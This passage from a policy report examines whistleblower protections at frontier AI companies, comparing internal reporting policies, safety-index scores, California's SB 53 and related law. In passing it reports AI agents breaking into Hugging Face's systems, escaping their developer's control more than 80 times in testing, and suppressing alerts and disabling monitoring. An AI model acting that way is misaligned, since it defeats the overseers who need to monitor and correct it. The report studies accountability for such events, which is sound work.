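The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI still named METR as one of its four assessors on November 16, but the access was much narrower than Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The dismissals may have contributed to this retreat, but an ordinary wish to protect secrets would explain it just as well.

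OpenAI's protocols for the assessors have a section on "Employee discussions and attestation", so it expects its staff to talk to them. The known rule on attestation stops Apollo from publishing unconfirmed remarks by staff, which should make OpenAI less worried about careless ones. But the rule does not cover which facts employees may share, whether they may approach an assessor without a manager, or whether they may continue the conversation on Signal. OpenAI may have given its staff fuller instructions privately. If it has, publishing them would meet the researchers' request and let outsiders judge how freely employees can speak.

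The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules are useful in a small field where people often know each other from previous jobs. Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. These connections help information reach evaluators, but they also make it harder for a company to tell an authorised conversation from a leak.

Attestation can also expose an employee. Suppose the engineer tells Apollo that one model ran without a monitor, a fact only four people know. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it, OpenAI learns that one of the four has talked. Apollo could protect the engineer by requesting the monitoring logs for every model over several months and finding the gap itself. That would work only if OpenAI agreed to hand over the logs and the engineer had felt safe enough to mention the model.

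## Internal reporting policies at AI companies

An OpenAI employee who has become wary of talking to METR can still report a problem inside the company. Other large AI developers also have internal reporting channels, but only a few publish their rules. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that Karl Koch helps to lead, began a campaign for six companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Five had not done so: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, according to a press release from Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI. The sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements.

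AIWI argues that internal reporting policies contain no trade secrets, and that outsiders need to read them to find gaps. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees. That is a poor reason, because an evaluator deciding how far to trust xAI would want to know whether its employees can safely contradict it.

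Anthropic published part of its internal reporting policy in December 2025, and in January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. By early June the other four companies had not published theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### How OpenAI would handle the engineer's report

Suppose the hypothetical engineer, who knows that one model ran unmonitored for nine days, works at OpenAI. Under the company's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12 (OpenAI, 2026), the engineer can go to a manager, the compliance or legal team, human resources, or the company's hotline, the Integrity Line. The compliance team manages the hotline and can ask anonymous reporters questions without learning who they are. OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. But a report of something that only a few people know can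 still reveal who made it.

Someone then has to classify the report, because OpenAI treats "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns" differently. Misconduct is roughly conduct that breaks a law or a company policy. A safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. OpenAI's examples include weak monitoring and breaches of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, so the missing monitor is clearly a safety concern. The company's false statement to its evaluator is harder to classify, because OpenAI's examples for either category don't mention misleading evaluators, officials or the public. The statement would be misconduct if it broke a law, but a breach of OpenAI's own AI policies seems to count only if intentional, so if a colleague forgot to reconnect the logging, there may be no misconduct to investigate.

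Whether a report is classed as misconduct or a safety concern matters because only misconduct leads to a formal investigation with deadlines. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks investigators for conflicts of interest, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team tells the reporter when it has finished, but has no deadline. This process suits a dispute about whether a monitor is too lenient, which a human resources investigator could hardly settle. But anyone with the logs could find out in an afternoon whether a monitor was running, so an open-ended expert review makes much less sense for that question.

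The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face breach might have gained little from such a review. The compliance team could have closed the matter after concluding that the executives had made an informed decision. The policy also allows the team to take a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but doesn't require it to.

Reports about senior executives are another weak point. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the policy has no separate route for such reports and no right of appeal. Investigators may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations, but they take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy lists neither as a contact, so an employee with a complaint about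 the chief executive would have to learn about that option elsewhere.

The policy has no step for correcting a false statement. Investigators consider improvements to policies and processes, but nobody has a duty to tell the evaluator that a statement was false. The engineer could get the monitor reconnected while the evaluator still believed it had never been off. Cruise's staff also had no such step after their crisis team disbanded.

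An engineer who took a correction to the evaluator, METR, without permission could be reported for misconduct. OpenAI lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company first, but it defines these as government bodies, such as Congress or California's attorney general, so METR does not qualify. OpenAI's examples of misconduct also include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unauthorised communication channels, which is close to what it later accused the three dismissed researchers of doing.

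### How Anthropic handles breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). An unpublished policy covers other violations of law and company rules. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains how reporting under the published policy works. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, the hotline company whose data Stubben and Welch studied. These reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's own conduct.

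Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would immediately understand an engineer's report that a monitor had stopped running, and could probably get it running again the same day. But the officer is also responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and may have approved the statement the engineer is disputing. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, which makes it awkward for her to receive a complaint about him. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

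The board should still hear about some cases. The version of the RSP in force until February 2026 required the officer to update directors regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, a right to regular briefings and the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports. If the briefings covered an employee's report, the trustees could respond by requesting such a review.

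The engineer might not know which policy to use. The published policy would apply if the RSP required the monitor, but the engineer might need the unpublished one if Anthropic had only described the monitor to its evaluator. AIWI called the division between the two policies "a bit confusing". An update Anthropic published in March lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help in doubtful cases.

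In a Future of Life Institute survey, Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy explicitly covers misleading evaluators, regulators or the public about what its models can do, as well as gaps between its public claims and its internal practices. OpenAI did not select that option. But the institute gave Anthropic zero for acknowledging reports within a week, giving feedback within three months and allowing appeals.

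Anthropic describes raising a concern internally about its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a legally protected activity. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) was still trying to establish which law this relied on. The legal basis matters because company policies in the United States usually aren't enforceable by employees in court, and most contracts let the employer dismiss people at will. If no statute protects the report, a company that breaks its own promise not to retaliate may face little beyond bad publicity.

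At least one AI company has publicly corrected its safety record. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic admitted that it had completed some evaluations three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal in every case. These were small admissions, and Anthropic attributed them to its own review, not to a whistleblower. But they show that a company can correct its safety record without giving away secrets, and it could disclose the engineer's nine days in the same way.

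### What the other companies have made public

The table compares six companies, using their own documents and their answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, 2026. xAI's answers date from 2025. "Company says yes" means the company selected this option in the survey but has not published the wording. A dash means the survey contains no answer. The survey did not include Microsoft.

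| Company | Is the policy published? | Who may use it? | Breaches of the safety framework? | Misleading evaluators or officials? | Who investigates? | Outcomes published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Employees, contractors and others providing services | Yes | Not mentioned | Compliance, employee relations or security teams; compliance reviews safety concerns | No |
| Anthropic | Only for RSP breaches | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners | Yes | Company says yes | Responsible Scaling Officer receives RSP reports | No |
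| Google DeepMind | Not public, apart from a general code | Employees, temporary staff, contractors, vendors, interns | Company says yes | Company says yes | Not public | No |
| Meta | Not public, apart from a general code | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners | Company says yes | Company says yes | Not public | No |
| Microsoft | General code only | Employees and outsiders | Yes, under its 2025 safety framework | — | — | Yes, for the whole company |
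| xAI | Not public | Employees | Only if they break a law | Only if it breaks a law | Not public | No |

Google DeepMind's staff use its parent company's reporting channels. Google tells them to contact a manager, human resources, its ethics team or the Alphabet Helpline, and says they can also report violations of law to a government agency. The helpline accepts anonymous reports, but Alphabet warns that it cannot contact people who report anonymously, so they have to check back for questions. If an engineer anonymously reports an unmonitored model and never checks back, and the investigator needs to know which machines it ran on, the report will probably be of no use.

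Meta was still developing a procedure for reports about AI risk when it answered the survey. All such reports would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. These recipients have the expertise to assess the reports, but the chief AI officer runs the work that the reports would criticise. Sending a copy to a board committee would reduce this conflict of interest.

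xAI has said that its employees can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The engineer's report would probably not qualify, since a gap in monitoring that has already ended is hardly an imminent threat. The accounting hotline that Sarbanes-Oxley requires of its listed parent, SpaceX, need not accept complaints about AI safety.

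### The AI Safety Index and its scores

The Future of Life Institute assesses how much of its whistleblowing policy a company has published, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. It collects some of the evidence through 16 survey questions on topics such as who can investigate senior managers, how quickly people who report concerns get an answer, and whether confidentiality agreements could deter them.

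To rate policy quality, the institute scores 29 items from 0 to 10, based on international standards and some AI-specific requirements. It sorts the items into five groups, and the overall score matches the average of the five group scores. The table shows the July 2026 results for the five highest-scoring companies. Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

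| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring of the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the Integrity Line offers it. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's. The companies differ much more clearly on the item about deceiving evaluators, regulators or the public, where Anthropic, Google and Meta received 10, OpenAI 2 and xAI 0.

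The scores for Google and Meta rest largely on the companies' own multiple-choice answers, and OpenAI's answers show why that is a problem. One question asked whether a company protects staff who go to regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most generous answer, "broadly protected", and added a note that its policy covers disclosures to government agencies. Its published policy gives no general protection for talking to journalists and mentions it only in an appendix on European Union law. Readers can check this because OpenAI published the policy, and the institute gave OpenAI only half marks on the point. Nobody outside Google can check Google's answers in the same way, yet Google scored slightly higher overall.

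The institute also gives a zero when it finds no information. The zeros for monitoring therefore mean that most of the companies have shown no evidence of tracking how well their reporting channels work, though some may do so privately.

None of these scores measures whether a reporting channel works. Meta received full marks for listing the forms of retaliation it prohibits, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. In July Senator Grassley (2026) asked Meta about an allegation, still unproven, that it had dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers for cooperating with his office. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta's enforcement of the agreement in a separate assessment of the company's culture, so a reader who looked only at the 4.7 would miss it.

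OpenAI's score has a similar limit. The institute stopped collecting evidence months before the public learned of the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach, and before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. These events might not have changed the policy score, because the policy's wording stayed the same.

AIWI states that its ratings in *AI Companies* grade only transparency. A company reaches Level 0 by saying that it has a policy, Level 1 by publishing it and Level 2 by publishing evidence of how the system performs. A company could therefore reach Level 2 with a terrible policy and figures showing widespread retaliation, though publishing them would at least let employees know not to trust the internal reporting channel.

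### Whether to report internally first

If the missing monitor was an honest mistake, the engineer should almost certainly tell the company first. A colleague could reconnect the logging within an hour, while a government agency might take weeks to find someone who understood the complaint. Colleagues also know the context and might point out that a second monitor covered the model, which would save the engineer from making a false accusation. An internal report also avoids the legal risk of giving technical secrets to outsiders.

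Internal reporting is riskier if someone misled the evaluator deliberately, because the report warns that person, who can delete logs, prepare an explanation or start building a case for dismissing the engineer. Tyler Shultz's email at Theranos, for example, produced only a demand for an apology. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, because the lawyers must act in the company's interest.

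Two figures that AIWI cites seem to support this advice. About 75% of people who won SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first reported internally, but so had 95% of people in retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If both figures described the same population, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of everyone else:

(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3

But award winners are not typical whistleblowers. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally first, the ratio falls to about two, and if 95% do, there is no difference. Some difference would be unsurprising, because managers can hardly punish a report they don't know about. The figures support caution, but the engineer cannot use them to judge how dangerous an internal report is.

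The engineer's main difficulty is not knowing whether the false statement was a mistake. The engineer can consider who would receive the report and whether correcting the statement would hurt that person. If the only possible recipient approved the claim, the engineer has a strong reason to consult an independent lawyer and report to an authority before the company, or to both at once. AIWI recommends getting legal advice before reporting any serious danger.

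Companies can make internal reporting the better choice by sending each report to a director or outside investigator at the same time as management. The director or investigator could order staff to preserve the logs before anyone deleted them, and managers could not bury a report by keeping it to themselves. The company would keep the advantages of speed and context.

### Usage figures that would help outsiders judge a channel

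None of the AI developers that AIWI rates publishes regular figures on how its internal reporting channel performs. Microsoft, by contrast, releases annual whistleblowing statistics, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published some. During a review of the RSP, Anthropic did give METR informal information about its channel's use, and it has promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews.

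The number of reports is the easiest figure to publish but means little by itself. Suppose two companies each receive 20 safety reports in a year, and anonymous surveys find that 25 employees at the first and 200 at the second saw something they thought they should report. Most of those employees may have used the reporting channel at the first company, but at least nine in ten did not use it at the second. A company should therefore publish the number of reports alongside the results of such a survey, including how many staff know about the channel and trust it. In AIWI's interviews, many people at AI companies did not know or understand their employer's system, and one said it felt uncomfortable even to ask. The Future of Life Institute suggests that companies aim for at least 70% of staff to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

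Outsiders also need to know what happened to the people who reported. Useful figures include the number of retaliation complaints and the share of reporters who left within a year compared with similar colleagues. When there are few reporters, that share can be high by chance. If 15% of staff normally leave each year, a company with 20 reporters should expect three to leave, but five or more will leave about 17% of the time by chance alone. Combining several years would make the comparison more reliable and individuals harder to identify.

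The most valuable figures for auditors would cover internal reports that a company statement was false or incomplete. A company could publish how many such reports it received, how many it confirmed, how many reached the board, and how long it took to send corrections to the people who had relied on the statements. These figures would not reveal the details of a model. If they showed that a company had confirmed making six false statements to evaluators and had corrected two, the evaluators would know to ask about the other four.

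A company could still classify an awkward report as an ordinary disagreement and leave it out of the count, so someone independent of management has to check the files. Internal auditors are well placed to do this because they report to the board. Gomez and colleagues include escalation routes among the governance controls that internal auditors could examine, and judge that such audits cost less and stay current longer than audits of models. Auditors could sample closed reports, check how the company classified each one, and confirm that any evaluator who received a false statement also received the correction.

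## California's law on frontier AI whistleblowers

Companies can change their internal reporting policies at any time, but since January 1, 2026, California has set a legal minimum for developers of the most capable AI models through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. State senator Scott Wiener's original bill was largely about whistleblowers. In July 2025 he added rules on what companies must publish, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Those rules also matter to whistleblowers because American law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and before they took effect a company could often mislead an evaluator or the public about AI safety without breaking any law.

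### The duties that make a false statement unlawful

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

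Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally, including the risk that they get around oversight. The company decides most of the content. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

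The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people can readily find elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

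Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most incidents covered by the definition involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The only other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

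OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without killing or injuring anyone, so the duty to report probably did not apply. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text excludes deception only during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", so a test with another purpose, such as measuring hacking skill, might not qualify. Wiener has called the law's failure to cover the breach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

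The most useful part of SB 53 for audits is its ban on false statements. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or their management of those risks. Large developers also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

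This wording does not limit the ban to public statements. Suppose the company in the running example told METR that it monitored every model, while one model ran unmonitored for nine days. If the monitoring was part of how the company managed catastrophic risk, the statement to METR could be unlawful. SEC Rule 13b2-2, by contrast, protects only accountants from being misled. No court is known to have decided whether SB 53 covers a private conversation with an evaluator. The company could also argue that it honestly and reasonably believed the monitor was running, though that defence would be weaker once the engineer had told a manager that it was not.

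The act also limits what companies can redact from the documents it requires them to publish. They may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An employee who thinks a company redacted something only because it was embarrassing can therefore tell the attorney general about a document the company was legally required to keep.

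A large developer that breaks these rules, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company in this group. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act also bars frontier developers with less revenue from lying about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty for those that do.

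### Who may report what, and to whom

The whistleblower rules are in a new chapter of California's Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the logging servers might, since monitoring is one way to manage such risks, but a company could argue that the engineer is responsible only for keeping them running. A recruiter who happens to read an alarming email almost certainly does not qualify.

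The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act, for example by making a false statement or departing from its published framework. The act still protects an employee whose reasonable belief turns out to be wrong.

The danger can come from a model of any size. The Labor Code chapter refers to foundation models, a category with no minimum amount of computing, whereas the ban on false statements concerns frontier models. A researcher at a frontier developer could therefore report a catastrophic danger from a small model even if the ban did not cover the company's statements about that model.

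The act names four recipients for protected reports: the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A human resources investigator may not be a covered employee, so a researcher who reports a danger internally would be safer telling a manager as well. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though members of the public can report incidents to it.

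Companies may not adopt a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. This would rule out one term alleged in the 2024 complaint about OpenAI, a requirement that employees get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. A ban on criticising the company in newspapers could still be legal if it allowed reports to the recipients named in the act. The act does not mention former employees. Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, through notices at work or in writing every year.

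### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

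These duties apply regardless of a company's own policy. OpenAI's published policy sets no deadline for handling a safety concern and does not require the compliance team to take it to the board. Under SB 53, however, a covered employee who uses the anonymous channel should get monthly updates, and directors should see the concern within about three months. The act only partly resolves a question AIWI raised about Anthropic's description of internal reports of Responsible Scaling Policy breaches as legally protected. That policy is voluntary and separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is Anthropic's framework under SB 53. A covered employee who reports a breach of the voluntary policy to a manager can therefore rely on SB 53 only if the same conduct also appears to violate the act or to create a specific catastrophic danger.

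But a quarter is much longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and a company can comply by writing every month that it is still investigating. The company also has no duty to correct what it told an evaluator.

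If a company retaliates, the employee can sue under the contributing-factor standard, the same test as in *Murray v. UBS*. The act lets courts award legal fees to employees who win. An employee who shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred can also get a temporary order against the company early in the case, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to grant one, the judge must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees.

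This early relief could matter more than money to some researchers. Ganz and Koch point out that many AI workers in the United States are not citizens and may lose their visas if they lose their jobs, which would make it hard to stay and fight a lawsuit. An order that kept such a researcher employed could avoid this problem. The act does not mention back pay or lost equity, though it preserves remedies under other laws.

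### The older law behind SB 53

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in any job, including many whom SB 53 leaves out. They must have reasonable cause to believe that they are revealing a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. They can report to any government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or another employee who can investigate or correct the violation. They can also give evidence to a public body conducting an inquiry.

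SB 53 states that it does not limit section 1102.5, including the right of employees who are not "covered employees" to report violations of SB 53. The recruiter who read the alarming email could therefore tell the attorney general that the company had lied about following its framework. Because SB 53 made certain false statements illegal, nearly every employee of a frontier developer can now report them under the older law.

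Section 1102.5 protects whistleblowers better than SB 53 in two other respects. It protects a report even when reporting is part of the employee's job, which SB 53 does not address. Ganz and Koch warn that without such a provision, an employer may argue that safety researchers who raise concerns are merely doing their work. Section 1102.5 also protects people whose employer punishes them because it believes they have reported, or may report, a violation. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the section covers a report of something the recipient already knows. An employee at a company like Cruise, where over a hundred people knew the same fact, would therefore not lose protection because someone else had mentioned it first.

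But section 1102.5 does not protect a report that alleges only danger. It also generally excludes independent contractors, although courts look at the actual working relationship and may decide that someone called a contractor is legally an employee.

### Four reports, tested against the text

The table applies both laws to four reports, assuming that each reporter's belief is reasonable.

| Report | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
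|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that a claim in the published framework is false | Protected | Protected |
| A contractor does the same | Not protected | Protected only if the contractor is legally an employee |
| An engineer tells an outside evaluator instead | Not protected | Not protected |
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general about a serious catastrophic danger that breaks no rule | Protected | Not protected |

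The researcher in the first row has a strong case, but the company may say that it made the false claim in good faith, and the researcher cannot know what executives believed when they approved it. If the company promised a monitor in its framework and the monitor did not run, the company also failed to comply with the framework, and good faith is no defence to that. The researcher should report both violations, because that makes the report harder to dismiss.

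A contractor may know the same facts as an employee, and the attorney general can use them just as well. The contractor would also have federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets in a confidential report. But the AI company can end the contract the next day. If an outside firm employs the contractor, section 1102.5 may protect the contractor from retaliation by that firm, but the AI company can still end its contract with the firm.

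SB 53 does not protect the engineer for telling METR the truth, even though it may forbid the company to mislead METR. If the engineer first reported to a manager or the attorney general, the company could not lawfully punish the engineer for that report. But if the engineer then told METR as well, the company could cite that disclosure as an independent reason for dismissal, though it would have to prove that it would have fired the engineer for that alone. The engineer also cannot count on the state to pass the report to METR, because the act lets the attorney general send employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies but does not mention evaluators.

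In the last row, SB 53 adds protection that California did not previously offer. Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and that the company's framework allows its release anyway. The company has followed its own rules and told no lies, so section 1102.5 does not apply. SB 53 still protects the researcher if the danger is specific and could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A product engineer with the same evidence would have no protection under either law. SB 53 would also not cover a general warning that AI might kill everyone, like the one Jacob Coxon posted on X, because the public is not among the recipients the law names.

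### What the law offers the three dismissed researchers

Korbak and Balesni, two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, were probably covered employees, since they studied the risks of models escaping oversight. Wang managed programmes on the safety team, so her status depends on her responsibilities. Their main difficulty would be identifying a protected report they had made. NPR reported their claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, but SB 53 does not protect employees simply for being outspoken. It also allows OpenAI to discipline staff for giving confidential information to METR or Redwood.

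SB 53 might protect conversations inside OpenAI. Balesni could rely on it if he told an executive with authority over him that a planned change would create a specific danger of losing control of a model, but probably not if he argued only in general terms for keeping models' reasoning readable. The public accounts do not show which is closer to what he said.

Section 1102.5 offers another possible basis for a claim, because it also covers reports that an employer fears an employee will make. The attorney general was already investigating OpenAI by early October. Evidence that managers dismissed someone because they expected that person to tell investigators about a violation would support this claim, but no such evidence is public. None of the three is publicly known to have sued under either law. On present evidence, they might have a case based on internal reports, but one based on their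 contact with evaluators looks weak.

### The argument over the narrow scope

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, supports this criticism because it would have protected corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Ganz and Koch also object that SB 53 lists only certain paths to catastrophe. A list is least helpful when a danger is one that lawmakers did not think of, and employees may be the first to notice such a danger.

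The example from the first section illustrates how narrow eligibility can weaken the law's effect. When ten people knew of a problem, raising each person's chance of reporting it from 1% to 5% raised the chance of discovery from 28% to 52%. Suppose legal protection has this effect, but the problem is a danger that breaks no law and only three of the ten are covered employees. The chance of discovery then rises from 28% to only 36%, about a third of the gain from protecting all ten. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why it matters that the people outside the safety team may outnumber those within it.

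Secrecy, one argument for SB 53's narrow coverage, is a better reason to limit who receives reports than who may make them. A product engineer who writes to the attorney general reveals no more than a safety researcher who sends the same letter. To protect secrets, the law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on.

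The political reply is stronger. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups would support it only with changes. A floor analysis by the California Legislature called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Both descriptions can be right. After the veto, supporters had reason to think that a broader bill would not become law. That explains why lawmakers accepted the limits in 2025, but it is not a reason to keep them now that the law is in force and OpenAI itself has asked for stronger rules.

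### Complaints so far, and the first official counts

The first public allegation of a violation came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra protection at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

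An employee who had worked on the framework could have helped settle this, since they might know whether OpenAI's staff had always read the requirement that way or had adopted the reading shortly before the release. Internal messages could also show this. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

The caption of the state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The suit accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Employees could supply some of those details with legal protection. The suit also mentions OpenAI's discovery that agents it used internally could suppress alerts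 and disable monitoring, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Of everything disclosed so far, this finding comes closest to the kind of deception SB 53 requires companies to report even when nobody is hurt, though the state would still need to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties. When four nonprofits sued five AI companies in November, they relied on the unfair competition law and asked for a court order, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

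Nobody outside the government yet knows how many employees have used the new protections. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. It need not include reports from contractors and other employees. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing similar information about safety incidents. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer.

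### New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law, the RAISE Act, appears to have no whistleblower chapter like California's, so employees there would rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than SB 53 in important ways. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, in any role, and protects reports of either lawbreaking or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of casualties. Ganz and Koch recommend that standard for AI laws. A contractor in New York who told the state's attorney general that a framework claim was false could therefore have protection that a contractor in California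 would lack. Workers must usually try to alert the employer before going to a public body, but exceptions include imminent danger and a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence. An engineer who told only METR would still be unprotected, because METR is neither a supervisor nor a public body.

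## European Union rules and proposals in the US Congress

An engineer who tells only METR that an AI company's claim is false has no clear protection under California's or New York's law. The European Union's whistleblower law is broader and has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026. A bill written for AI workers is pending in Congress, along with three that would require outside examination of the most capable models. For each of these laws and bills, the main questions are whom it protects, what those people can report and to whom, what they can recover after retaliation, and whether it covers false statements to an auditor or the public.

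### The EU Whistleblower Directive

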